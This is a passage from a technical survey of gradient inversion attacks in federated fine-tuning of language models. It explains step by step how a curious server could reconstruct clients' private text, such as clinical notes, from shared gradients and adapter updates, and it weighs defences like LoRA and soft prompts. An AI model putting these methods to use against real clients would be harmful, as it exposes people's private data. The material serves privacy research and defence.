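| FedBPT | vectors in, scores out | prompt vector, step lengths, loss | 2 KB | yes, and it needs them |
| Fed-BBPT, classification | text in, probabilities or loss out | table of token probabilities | 16 KB | yes, but an average is enough |
| FedOne | text in, token probabilities out | table of token probabilities | 16 KB | yes, one client per round |
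| FedDTPT | text in, text out | prompt of about 150 tokens | 0.6 KB | yes, and it needs them |
| FedPOB | text in, text out | matrix and vector | 2.4 MB | yes, but a sum is enough |
| FedKSeed | all weights | seeds and slopes | 1.6 KB | yes, but a sum is enough |
| DeComFL | all weights | slopes for shared seeds | a few bytes per step | yes, but an average should be enough |
| FedMeZO | all weights | all weights | 5 GB for 1.3 billion weights | yes, but an average is enough |

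## How can private text be recovered from a gradient?

In FedAvg and most of its variants, each client updates the model's weights using gradients computed from its private text, then sends the new weights to the server. An honest-but-curious server can try to recover the text from those weights without altering anything it sends out. The attack is easiest to understand when a client trains the full model and the server sees that client's update separately from the others.

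### From an update to a gradient

If a client takes one plain training step, a server that knows the learning rate $\eta$ can recover the gradient from the change in weights:

$$g = -\frac{w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}}}{\eta}$$

For example, if a weight falls from 0.300 to 0.298 at a learning rate of 0.01, its gradient was 0.2. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, checked this by training the last layer of an image classifier. The gradient the server computed from the update was identical to the one they captured inside the client. Averaging doesn't prevent the calculation. If ten clients each take one step, the change in the averaged model gives the gradient of their pooled data.

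When a client takes many steps, the division gives only the sum of the gradients from those steps. The server doesn't receive the intermediate weights at which the client computed the later gradients, or a record of which examples were in each batch.

Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging*, got around this by simulating the client. Their attack starts from random images, runs the client's training procedure on them, and compares the resulting weights with the ones the client sent. It then adjusts the images to reduce the difference, and repeats. An extra term uses the fact that every pass goes over the same images in a different order. With handwritten characters, and clients that made ten passes over ten batches of five images, the attack recovered more than 45% of the images on average, compared with less than 10% for a baseline attack. The server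 must know the client's learning rate, batch size and number of passes to run the simulation.

### What a linear layer gives away

A linear layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix and adds a bias: $y = Wx + b$. Let $\delta$ be the *error signal*, the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta x^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta$$

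A layer's weight gradient is its input multiplied by the error signal, and its bias gradient is the error signal. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore gives the input. Suppose a layer has one output, the input is (2, −1, 3) and the error signal is 0.5. The weight gradient is then (1, −0.5, 1.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives (2, −1, 3).

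With a second input in the batch, the gradients add up:

| Input | Error signal | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, 3) | 0.5 | (1, −0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 |
| (0, 4, 1) | 0.25 | (0, 1, 0.25) | 0.25 |
| Both together | | (1, 0.5, 1.75) | 0.75 |

Division now gives (1.33, 0.67, 2.33). This is two thirds of the first input plus one third of the second, and many other pairs of inputs could have produced it.

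This problem occurs with text even in a batch of one, because each token passes through the layer as a separate input. For a clinical note of 300 tokens, division returns a mixture of 300 vectors.

### Why text differs from images

Researchers first developed these attacks for images. A pixel can take almost any brightness, so an attacker can improve a guess in small steps, and a guess with small errors in every pixel still looks like the original. Text is harder to recover because there is no token halfway between two others, and one wrong token can change the meaning, as when picking "malignant" instead of "benign" reverses a diagnosis.

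Another difficulty is that an attack may find all the words but put them in the wrong order. Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2022) explain in *LAMP* that "weather is nice" and "nice weather is" can produce similar gradients, depending on how much the model's position information affects its output.

But a fixed vocabulary also helps the attacker, because a computer can easily test each of 50,000 tokens, whereas there are too many possible image patches to list. The most accurate text attacks use this advantage.

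### Which words were in the text

If clients also train the embedding table, the server can identify the words in their text without any search. The table has one row per token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up only the rows for tokens in the input. The other rows have no effect on the loss, so their gradient is zero. In a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a note with 180 different tokens produces nonzero gradients in only 180 rows, and the positions of those rows identify the tokens.

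This leak persists after many local training steps, because a row of the embedding table that never receives a gradient doesn't change. The leak is less clear when the model also uses this table to score output words, since training then changes every row and the server has to look for unusually large changes.

The rows reveal which tokens are present but not their order. In *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe an attack, APRIL, that uses the gradients of a trainable position table to recover the full sequence from a batch of one. These gradients help because models such as BERT add a position vector to each token's embedding, so the loss has the same derivative with respect to both. If no token repeats, the gradient for position 5 therefore equals the gradient for the token at position 5.

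Clients can prevent both leaks by freezing the two tables. Feng and colleagues note that this doesn't reduce the model's usefulness. Of the attacks that follow, only FILM reads tokens from these tables.

### Matching the gradient

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the basic method in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), usually shortened to DLG. The attacker looks for a made-up text whose gradient matches the client's:

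$$x^* = \arg\min_{x}\; D\big(\nabla_w L(x, y),\; g\big)$$

Here $x$ is a sequence of embedding vectors, $y$ is the label, $g$ is the client's gradient, and $D$ measures the distance between two gradients. The search goes like this:

1. Fill $x$ with random vectors, and guess $y$ if it is unknown.
2. Compute the gradient that the model would produce for $x$ and $y$.
3. Measure its distance from $g$.
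4. Adjust $x$ slightly to reduce the distance, and return to step 2.
5. When the distance stops falling, replace each vector with the nearest token embedding.

Step 4 differentiates a gradient, which takes a lot of computation for large models. The search can also get stuck on a wrong text whose gradient matches fairly well. Even a close match doesn't guarantee a good reconstruction. Perifanis and Pavlidis reduced the mismatch by almost three orders of magnitude, but recovered generic drawings of a star or a triangle instead of the client's own sketches. Their clients trained only the last layer, so many different sketches could produce nearly the same gradient.

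Feng and colleagues ran DLG on single short sentences with BERT-large, an encoder model slightly smaller than RoBERTa-large. The recovered text scored 51.4 on ROUGE-1, which measures overlap with the original in single words, and 7.5 on ROUGE-2, which measures overlap in pairs of adjacent words. A perfect match scores 100. DLG therefore found about half the words but put very few of them next to the right neighbours. TAG, a 2021 refinement of DLG, also uses the absolute differences between the two gradients, which improves word recovery but has little effect on word order.

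### Adding a language model

Balunović and colleagues use a language model to fix the order. Their attack, LAMP, alternates between gradient matching and rearranging the words. After a series of small adjustments to the vectors, it generates new candidates by swapping two tokens, moving a token or a phrase, or moving the start of the text to the end. It keeps a candidate if this lowers the sum

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}}$$

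where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is mainly the gradient mismatch and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}}$ is low for text that GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, finds probable. The constant $\alpha$ balances the two. If $\alpha$ is too high, the attack produces fluent text that has little to do with the client's. LAMP also keeps the average length of the vectors close to that of real embeddings, because they otherwise tend to grow during the search.

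*DAGER* (2024), which presents a later attack, compares TAG and LAMP. The table shows ROUGE-1 before the slash and ROUGE-2 after it. Sentences in CoLA typically have 5 to 9 words, and film reviews in Rotten Tomatoes have 14 to 27.

| Model and texts | Batch size | TAG | LAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, CoLA | 1 | 78.9 / 10.3 | 89.6 / 51.9 |
| BERT, CoLA | 8 | 45.9 / 3.9 | 52.9 / 13.1 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 1 | 60.1 / 3.3 | 64.7 / 16.5 |
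| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 8 | 25.4 / 0.9 | 27.3 / 2.0 |
| GPT-2, CoLA | 1 | 7.0 / 0.5 | 73.3 / 43.3 |
| GPT-2, CoLA | 8 | 5.3 / 0.4 | 8.9 / 1.9 |

The language model greatly improves the word order for a single short sentence, but LAMP recovers almost no adjacent word pairs from eight film reviews. LAMP also assumes that the attacker knows each text's label and length. With two classes, trying every combination of labels is feasible for a few texts, but a batch of 32 has more than four billion combinations.

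*Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents FILM, an attack that reads the set of tokens from the embedding table's gradient and then uses the trained model to arrange them. It doesn't use gradient matching. A GPT-2 model trained on a client's text partly memorises it, so it tends to give the original sentence a high probability. FILM fails if clients freeze the embedding table. It is also less effective on a client's first update than on later ones, because it depends on how much the model has memorised.

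### Testing tokens against the gradient

DAGER makes use of the mixtures that defeated simple division. A layer with several outputs has a separate error signal for each, so its gradient contains several different mixtures of the same inputs. In the example above, suppose the layer has a second output, with error signals of 0.1 for the first input and −0.3 for the second. Its weight gradient is

$$0.1 \times (2, -1, 3) - 0.3 \times (0, 4, 1) = (0.2, -1.3, 0)$$

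The server now has two mixtures, (1, 0.5, 1.75) and (0.2, −1.3, 0). Two such vectors define a plane through the origin, and both inputs must lie in it. If the inputs are token embeddings, the server can measure how far each token in the vocabulary lies from the plane. The embeddings here are made up:

| Token | Embedding | Distance from the plane |
|---|---|---|
| appointment | (2, −1, 3) | 0 |
| missed | (0, 4, 1) | 0 |
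| aspirin | (1, 1, 1) | 0.45 |
| Tuesday | (3, 1, 2) | 1.62 |

The server concludes that the client's text contains "appointment" and "missed". It has not separated the mixture or matched any gradient.

In a real model, DAGER applies the test to the query matrix in the first attention layer. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_Q} = Z^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial Q}$$

where $Z$ has one row for each of the batch's $b$ tokens and $d$ columns, and $Q$ is the layer's output. Every column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of $Z$, which are the embeddings of the client's tokens. If $b$ is smaller than $d$ and the error signals are linearly independent, the columns span exactly the same space as those embeddings. That space fills only part of the $d$ available dimensions, so a random vector almost never lies in it. The test also doesn't require the learning rate, because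 multiplying a gradient by a constant doesn't change the space it spans.

Computers round numbers, so in practice DAGER accepts a token if its distance is below a small threshold. GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. For a batch of 32 texts totaling 391 tokens, this first test left fewer than 300 candidates for the opening words.

DAGER finds the order by testing partial sentences against the gradient of the second attention layer. GPT-2 and Llama are *decoders*, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the second layer's input at position 2 depends only on the first two tokens. The server can compute this input for "Patient missed" and for "Patient appointment", and keep whichever lies in the space spanned by the gradient. It then adds a third token, and so on. In the batch of 32 texts, adding this test reduced the candidates for the opening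 words to exactly the 32 correct ones.

BERT and RoBERTa are *encoders*, in which each token's representation can depend on the whole text. The second-layer input at position 2 changes with every later word, so the server can only test guesses of the complete sentence. DAGER limits this search to ten million sequences.

### How much DAGER recovers

On GPT-2, DAGER scored at least 99.3 on ROUGE-1 for every batch size from one to eight, without knowing the labels or the lengths of the texts. It recovered a 512-token passage from a court case perfectly, whereas LAMP scored 10.1. DAGER took 3.5 hours on a hundred batches of eight film reviews, compared with about 50 for LAMP.

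Larger batches show where the method breaks down. These are ROUGE-1 scores on Rotten Tomatoes:

| Batch size | GPT-2 (768 dimensions) | Llama 2, 7 billion weights (4,096 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 32 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 97.9 |
| 128 | 0.0 | 99.7 |

Once the batch contains as many tokens as the model has dimensions, the gradient can span the entire space, in which case every token in the vocabulary passes the test. In the three-dimensional example, a third independent input would cause this. Larger models have more dimensions, so an attacker can recover larger batches from their gradients, although each batch of 128 took more than two hours on Llama 2.

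On BERT, DAGER recovered single texts perfectly. For batches of eight, its ROUGE-1 score fell to 67.8 on CoLA and 37.1 on Rotten Tomatoes, because the number of possible sentences grows too quickly for the search.

Text can still be recovered when a client takes several local steps before sharing its update. The inputs to the first attention layer come directly from the embedding table, so if that table doesn't change, they are the same at every step. All the client's gradients for that layer then span the same space, and so does their sum. The inputs to the second layer change with the weights, but only slightly at a low learning rate. *DAGER* tests this on GPT-2 with 16 film reviews in batches of four. ROUGE-1 was 95.4 after ten passes and 96.0 after twenty. Raising the learning rate fivefold reduced it to 84.2.

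In this setting, however, the token limit applies to all the text the client uses in a round, not to a single batch. The calculation also assumes plain gradient steps. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so its updates generally don't stay in the space that the embeddings span.

### Allowing for dropout

GRAB, an attack by Feng and colleagues, handles *dropout*, a common training technique that earlier studies often turned off. Dropout randomly disables parts of the network at every step to prevent overfitting. An attacker who guesses the correct text but the wrong dropout pattern therefore gets a gradient that doesn't match the shared one.

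GRAB starts from a random guess for the pattern and adjusts it together with the text and the labels. To arrange the recovered words, it goes through the sentence position by position, tries each word there, and keeps the four versions whose gradients match best. It can also place a padding token, which marks the end of a shorter text, so it doesn't need to know each text's length.

The paper's headline recovery rate of up to 92.9% comes from BERT-base with dropout turned off and a trainable embedding table. Feng and colleagues also tested more realistic settings, with dropout on and the table frozen. For single CoLA sentences on BERT-large, the results were:

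| Attack | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| TAG | 61.1 | 8.0 |
| LAMP | 76.4 | 34.3 |
| GRAB, ignoring dropout | 64.6 | 29.3 |
| GRAB | 84.8 | 50.2 |

On RoBERTa-large, the model used in most of FedBPT's experiments, GRAB scored 74.1 and 33.2, but only 7.1 and 1.0 when it did not account for dropout. In an example that illustrates such scores, Feng and colleagues attacked a batch of two sentences on BERT-base. GRAB recovered one sentence exactly and returned the other, "was the child running to the car?", as "was running to the car the child?"

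GRAB performed about as well without knowing the labels or the lengths of the texts. On BERT-base, its ROUGE-1 without either was 80.7 for two sentences, 71.0 for eight and 53.8 for 32, compared with 79.3, 68.5 and 54.9 when it knew both. GRAB gets gradually worse as the batch grows, whereas DAGER fails suddenly at a certain number of tokens. But the texts were short, and even at its best GRAB got about a third of adjacent word pairs wrong in realistic settings.

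### Replacing the test with a search

DAGER's strict threshold makes it sensitive to small errors in the gradient. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same spaces but has no threshold for accepting tokens. It starts with random vectors in place of the embeddings and adjusts them until the inputs they produce in the first 15 layers are as close as possible to the spaces spanned by those layers' gradients. It then picks the nearest real token for each vector. An error that would make every token fail DAGER's test shifts TIGER's target only slightly.

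For decoders, TIGER recovers one token at a time. It tries 500 starting points for each token and adjusts each one 3,000 times. In the first position, it adds a penalty for repeating an opening word it has already found, because every recovered text in the batch would otherwise tend to start with the same word.

For encoders, the attack adjusts the whole batch at once. It also requires the recovered vectors to account for the entire space that the gradient spans. Without this condition, it tended to recover the same text several times, and ROUGE-1 fell from 72.2 to 41.4 in one test.

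Kalikman and colleagues attacked Gemma-3-4B, a decoder, with passages of 16 tokens. They also added random noise to the gradients, at levels well below the point where noise began to harm training. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores:

| Batch size | Noise | DAGER | TIGER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 93.7 | 98.8 |
| 8 | none | 85.8 | 92.2 |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0 | 97.4 |
| 8 | 0.00001 | 0.0 | 83.9 |
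| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 19.4 |

A tiny amount of noise therefore stops DAGER but not TIGER. Gradients in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, also stopped DAGER, while TIGER's score fell only from 99.1 to 94.5. DAGER's failure seems to conflict with the *DAGER* paper, which reports scores above 99 for Llama models at 16 bits. The difference may come from the number format or from the thresholds, since Kalikman and colleagues had to adapt DAGER to Gemma and kept a very strict threshold in the first layer.

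The improvement is largest for encoders. On EmbeddingGemma, a model with 300 million weights, TIGER scored 90.8 for a single passage and 60.3 for sixteen, while LAMP scored 9.8 and 23.3. For one passage of 256 tokens, TIGER recovered most of the words but not their order. Its ROUGE-1 was 64.5, while its ROUGE-L, which also depends on word order, was only 26.5.

LAMP's 9.8 is also a reminder that scores from different papers aren't comparable. It had scored 89.6 on a single sentence with BERT.

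To use TIGER, an attacker must know the number and lengths of the texts, but not their labels. TIGER also loses its signal when the number of tokens approaches the model's dimension. Kalikman and colleagues tested only ten batches in each setting, all from Wikipedia articles. TIGER's starting points came from the same collection, but taking them from film reviews instead made almost no difference.

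### Are the attacks realistic?

Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, argue that gradient inversion poses little threat to practical federated systems. They say most studies let the client put all its data into one batch and take a single step, and many assume the attacker has information a real server would lack. In their tests with four small images, the reconstruction error was 0.02 after one local step, 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight. They consider an image unrecognisable when the error is above 0.1. They also found that attacks on nine image networks worked only early in training.

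These experiments tested gradient-matching attacks on images, so they don't settle the question for text. DAGER's results contradict several of the concerns. It worked after many local steps, and training GPT-2 for two more epochs only lowered ROUGE-1 for 32 film reviews from 98.0 to 96.4. Du and colleagues expect text generation to pose special difficulties, but DAGER scored above 99 on next-token prediction, and TIGER's results on Gemma come from the same task. Du and colleagues also expect large models to be harder to attack, but DAGER can recover more text from them.

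GRAB's results without labels and lengths show that an attack doesn't need some of the information that Du and colleagues consider unrealistic. A server may also know more than they assume, because it coordinates the training and may well have chosen the learning rate and the number of passes.

Du and colleagues are right that overlap scores are a poor measure of privacy. Their example is "The cat is on the mat" and "The cat is on the hat", which share almost all their words but mean different things. For a clinical note, an overlap score can overstate or understate how much private information was recovered. A reconstruction with 90% of the words may have the wrong diagnosis, while one with 30% may include the names of the patient and a drug.

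Their strongest argument is that an update can cover too much text for these attacks to recover. Suppose a hospital trains on 1,000 notes of 300 tokens each, or 300,000 tokens in total, before it sends an update. That is about 73 times the number of dimensions in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, so neither DAGER nor TIGER could distinguish the hospital's words from any others. Gradient matching would have to recover all 1,000 notes at once, and no test here comes close to that. If the hospital left the embedding table trainable, the server could still see which rare words occurred in the notes, but not which note each came from.

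A client with little data has no such protection. In FedBPT's experiments on film reviews, each client has about eight texts of 20 or 30 tokens, or roughly 200 tokens in total, far fewer than RoBERTa-large's 1,024 dimensions. DAGER's closest test used BERT and a batch of eight reviews from the same dataset, and the attack scored 74.1 on ROUGE-1 and 59.8 on ROUGE-2. A client that fine-tuned the whole model on so few texts and sent a plain gradient could therefore expose most of their words, many in the right order.

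## Does sharing only adapters or prompts prevent recovery?

Many federated clients never send the gradients that the most accurate text attacks need. A client that trains only an adapter or a soft prompt keeps the embedding table frozen, so the server can't identify tokens from the nonzero rows of the table's gradient. The query matrices stay frozen too, so the server doesn't receive the gradient that *DAGER* tests. The updates are also much smaller.

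The small size of the update protects the text less than it seems to, because text takes up very little space. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so a client's roughly 200 tokens in FedBPT's film-review tests fit into about 390 bytes. At four bytes per number, a rank-8 LoRA update for RoBERTa-large is about 8,000 times larger than the text, and a soft prompt of fifty vectors is about 500 times larger. Whether the text can be recovered depends on how it affects the numbers in the update. Researchers have recovered text from adapter updates without altering the model, but apparently not from the gradients of soft prompts.

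### What the two LoRA gradients contain

A LoRA layer computes $y = (W_0 + BA)x$, with $A$ and $B$ trainable. If $\delta$ is the error signal at $y$, the gradients for one token are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \delta\,(Ax)^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = (B^{\top}\delta)\,x^{\top}$$

For a longer text, the gradients of all its tokens add up. The gradient of $B$ contains each token's input $x$ only in the compressed form $Ax$, which has as many numbers as the rank $r$. The gradient of $A$ contains the full inputs, but it has only $r$ rows, each a mixture of all the tokens' inputs.

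Training usually starts with $B = 0$, which makes the first gradient of $A$ zero, so the server gets only compressed inputs. This protection lasts for a single step, because the first step makes $B$ nonzero and the second changes $A$ as well. If a client takes several steps before sending its first update, the update no longer has this protection.

The two-token example from the previous section shows what the rank does. The text consists of "appointment", with embedding (2, −1, 3), and "missed", with embedding (0, 4, 1). Their error signals are (0.5, 0.1) and (0.25, −0.3). Let the rank be 1 and $A = (1, 0, 1)$, so the compressed inputs are 5 and 1. At the start,

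$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = 5\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.1\end{pmatrix} + 1\begin{pmatrix}0.25\\-0.3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2.75\\0.2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = 0$$

Now suppose both entries of $B$ have grown to 1 and the error signals are unchanged. $B^{\top}\delta$ is 0.6 for the first token and −0.05 for the second, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = 0.6\,(2, -1, 3) - 0.05\,(0, 4, 1) = (1.2, -0.8, 1.75)$$

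With full fine-tuning, the server had two mixtures, which defined a plane containing both embeddings, but here it has only one, which defines a line that contains neither. If the text had been "appointment" alone, the gradient would have been (1.2, −0.6, 1.8), a multiple of that token's embedding, so the server could have identified the token.

| | Gradient of $B$ | Gradient of $A$ |
|---|---|---|
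| What it contains | mixtures of compressed inputs | up to $r$ mixtures of full inputs |
| At the start, with $B = 0$ | usually nonzero | zero |
| Span test when the text has more than $r$ different tokens | every token passes | the correct tokens generally fail |

At rank 8, the exact test therefore works for about eight different tokens, compared with up to 1,024 for full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large. The server can raise this limit somewhat by combining gradients from matrices that receive the same input. Hu and colleagues apply LoRA to the query and value matrices, which share an input, so the two gradients of $A$ together provide up to 16 mixtures.

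A server could also combine gradients from several rounds. If a client trains on the same few texts each time, the inputs to the first layer stay the same while $B$ and the error signals change, so every round can add new mixtures. In exact arithmetic, 13 rounds could cover 200 tokens. Successive gradients may be too similar for this to work in practice, and neither of the attacks described next uses this approach.

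### UTR: first the words, then the sentences

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, attack an older kind of adapter. It consists of a layer that narrows each vector to a "bottleneck", a ReLU function that sets negative values to zero, and a layer that widens the vector again. In their setup, one adapter comes directly after the embedding layer and others sit between the model's later layers. Their attack, UTR (Unordered-word-bag-based Text Reconstruction), works like this:

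1. For each neuron in the narrowing layer of the first adapter, the server divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient. This gives a mixture of the embeddings of all the tokens that activated the neuron.
2. It tests every token in the vocabulary against the space these mixtures span and keeps the ones that fit, within a small tolerance. The result is an unordered "word bag".
3. It builds sentences by adding one word from the bag at a time. It discards a candidate that repeats a word back to back, breaks a grammar rule or combines words that are too unrelated in meaning.
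4. It runs the remaining candidates through the frozen part of the model up to the next adapter and checks whether the resulting vectors lie in the space spanned by that adapter's gradient. It keeps the best candidates and returns to step 3.

Step 2 is DAGER's span test applied to a different matrix. Freezing the query matrix doesn't prevent the test, because the first adapter is trainable and also receives the embeddings directly.

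Chen and colleagues tested UTR on BERT, GPT2-Large and Qwen2.5-7B with a bottleneck half as wide as the model's own vectors. For batches of one to eight texts, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 were at least 99 on every model and dataset. Larger batches exposed a limit. These are ROUGE-1 scores, with bottleneck widths calculated from the model sizes in the paper:

| Model | Bottleneck | 128 CoLA sentences | 32 film reviews | 64 film reviews |
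|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 640 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,048 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Chen and colleagues prove that the attack can't identify more independent tokens than the bottleneck has neurons. This limit explains the failure on GPT-2 better than the cause they suggest, GPT-2's one-directional attention, which Qwen2.5 also has. Sixty-four reviews contain about 1,340 tokens, probably more than 640 of them different. The CoLA sentences contain about 990 tokens, but they are simple and repeat many words.

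The bottleneck is also unusually wide for a method meant to save bandwidth. Putting such an adapter after each of GPT2-Large's 36 layers would give clients about 59 million parameters to train. With a bottleneck of 32, the limit would be 32 different tokens, or one or two film reviews. Chen and colleagues found that the attack became less effective as they narrowed the bottleneck to an eighth of the model's width. Replacing ReLU with a smoother function, GELU, reduced recovery by about 15%. Using deeper adapters reduced it by about 10% for batches below 64 and 80% for larger ones.

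The BERT results are harder to assess, for two reasons. As written, the algorithm discards any partial sentence that fails the test in step 4, but BERT is an encoder, so a correct but unfinished sentence should usually fail. The paper doesn't explain how UTR avoids this problem. Its comparison with DAGER is also doubtful, because the DAGER scores it gives for BERT, such as 67.8 and 37.1 for batches of eight, are the same as those in *DAGER* for full fine-tuning.

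UTR requires an adapter right after the embedding layer. Chen and colleagues state that the attack doesn't directly apply to other methods, so their results don't show that a server can recover text from LoRA updates. Because of limited hardware, the experiments also used only the first two transformer layers of each model, but this is a smaller restriction because UTR needs only the first adapters.

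### FedSpy-LLM: matching what remains of the gradient

Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026), in *FEDSPY-LLM*, test LoRA as well as bottleneck adapters. Their attack combines gradient matching with the span test:

1. The server adjusts random vectors by gradient matching. It compares the directions of the gradients layer by layer, giving more weight to layers with large gradients.
2. A penalty keeps the vectors close to the space spanned by the gradient of the first attention layer.
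3. When the client trains adapters, the server adds a penalty on the "null space", the directions that the gradient doesn't cover.
4. The server then orders the recovered tokens. For each position, it tries every remaining token, computes the gradient of the partial sentence, and keeps the token whose gradient points most nearly in the same direction as the client's.

Step 4 makes a large difference. For four CoLA sentences with full fine-tuning of BERT, it raised ROUGE-2 from 13.4 to 90.1.

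Step 3 is less well justified because its penalty assumes that the true embeddings have little or no component in the null space. According to the LoRA formulas, this assumption is false when the text has more distinct tokens than the adapter's rank, so the penalty can pull the vectors away from the true embeddings. Meerza and colleagues don't report how the attack performs without the penalty.

They tested two federated methods. SLoRA, a version of LoRA with a better starting point, was run at rank 32, and FedAdapter, which uses bottleneck adapters, was run with a bottleneck of 32. The table shows ROUGE-1/ROUGE-2 scores for batches of four. The clinical notes come from MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records.

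| Model and texts | Full fine-tuning | SLoRA | FedAdapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, CoLA | 91.6 / 90.1 | 72.5 / 42.1 | 49.6 / 31.2 |
| GPT-2, CoLA | 94.3 / 91.2 | 61.9 / 40.3 | 45.7 / 33.3 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion), CoLA | 96.6 / 93.1 | 55.7 / 36.3 | 41.1 / 30.0 |
| GPT-2, film reviews | 91.2 / 86.8 | 73.1 / 69.7 | 54.7 / 53.1 |
| BERT, clinical notes | 66.9 / 53.2 | 53.6 / 42.4 | 40.1 / 32.1 |
| GPT-2, clinical notes | 88.1 / 81.8 | 66.1 / 62.7 | 54.1 / 46.7 |

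Adapters reduced recovery in every case, but much of the text was still recovered. For the clinical notes, the attack on GPT-2 with SLoRA recovered about two thirds of the words and most of the adjacent word pairs. FedSpy-LLM's lead over DAGER was sometimes small. On CoLA with GPT-2 and FedAdapter, DAGER scored 45.3 on ROUGE-1, only 0.4 points below FedSpy-LLM.

These scores are hard to reconcile with the rank limit. Four CoLA sentences contain about 31 tokens, which just fits within rank 32. Four film reviews contain about 84, and four clinical notes of up to 256 tokens contain far more. But with SLoRA and GPT-2, the attack recovered more of these longer texts than of the CoLA sentences. Gradient matching can use information from every layer, so it might recover more than the limit allows. DAGER relies on the span test and shouldn't be able to, but it scored 54.1 on the same clinical notes.

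One possible explanation is that the attacker in the experiments had access to the gradient of the first layer's query matrix. Step 2 uses this gradient, but clients don't send it if they train only LoRA matrices, and Meerza and colleagues don't say what replaces it. If the attacker did have it, the scores for adapters are too high.

The full fine-tuning results also conflict. For 32 CoLA sentences with the smallest GPT-2, FedSpy-LLM's ROUGE-1 is 63.6 in one table and 91.2 in another, and 91.2 is DAGER's score in the first table. An independent test with ordinary LoRA at rank 8 would therefore be valuable.

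Meerza and colleagues tested adapters only with batches of four, because the competing attacks recovered almost nothing from larger ones. FedSpy-LLM also needs each client's gradient separately, which secure aggregation would hide. It recovers less of longer texts, too. With full fine-tuning of BERT, it recovered nearly all the tokens of a single review up to length 40, but only a little over 70% at length 55.

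*Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) also reports that recovery of film-review text from GPT-2's adapter updates falls as the batch grows from one to eight. For images, *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) concludes that LoRA doesn't prevent leakage by itself. The attack works better when the server also tells clients to train position embeddings, which restores some of the spatial information that LoRA updates lack. A malicious server can go further and alter the model or adapter it sends out, as in *MineGrad* (2026) and *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026).

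### Why a soft prompt's gradient is harder to read

In *FedPrompt* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2022), clients send their trained soft prompts to the server, which averages them. The prompt in the original experiments had 20 vectors, or about 15,000 numbers for BERT. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as privacy-preserving. They acknowledge that gradient inversion is a danger and test added noise as a defence, but they don't run an inversion attack to measure how much a prompt reveals.

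A soft prompt differs from an adapter mainly because it is an input to the model, not a weight. A linear layer's weight gradient is $\delta x^{\top}$, the product of the error signal $\delta$ and the input $x$. The gradient with respect to the input is $W^{\top}\delta$, the error signal passed back through the known weights $W$. The private text affects $\delta$, but its embeddings don't appear as a factor in this gradient.

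The text and the prompt meet in the attention layers. Attention gives each position $i$ a weighted average of vectors computed from all positions:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} W_V z_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the vector at position $j$, which belongs to either the prompt or the text, and $W_V$ is the value matrix. The weight $a_{ij}$ depends on how well position $i$'s query, $W_Q z_i$, matches position $j$'s key, $W_K z_j$. A prompt vector $p_j$ therefore affects the loss through its value, its key and its query. For one attention head, and leaving out normalisation, the chain rule gives

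$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_j} = s_j + W_V^{\top}\sum_i a_{ij}\,g_i + W_K^{\top}\sum_i b_{ij}\,W_Q z_i + W_Q^{\top}\sum_i b_{ji}\,W_K z_i$$

where $g_i$ is the error signal at $o_i$, and $b_{ij} = a_{ij}\, g_i^{\top}(W_V z_j - o_i)/\sqrt{d}$, with $d$ as the length of a key. The term $s_j$ is the error signal that bypasses attention through the layer's shortcut connection.

The text's embeddings do appear in the last two sums, among the vectors $z_i$. But the server doesn't know their coefficients, which depend on the text and on everything the later layers do with it. The first two terms add further vectors that aren't mixtures of embeddings. The server therefore has no space that must contain the client's tokens, and the span test has nothing to work with. (In a decoder with the prompt at the front, the prompt can't draw on the text, so the text's embeddings drop out of the last sum.)

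Different texts can also produce similar gradients. In the second term, for example, an attention weight of 0.2 with an error of 0.5 contributes as much as a weight of 0.1 with an error of 1.0.

This prevents the server from reading the text directly from the gradient, but the server can still test guesses. It knows the model and the prompt it sent out, so it can compute the prompt gradient for any guessed text and compare it with the client's. If a hospital uses standard phrases, the server might need to test only a few versions of a note, such as one with "benign" and one with "malignant". The comparison is simplest when the client takes a single step on one note. In Zhao and colleagues' work, clients took up to 1,000 steps with the Adam optimizer before sending anything, so the server would have to simulate the whole run for each guess.

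### What attackers have recovered from prompts

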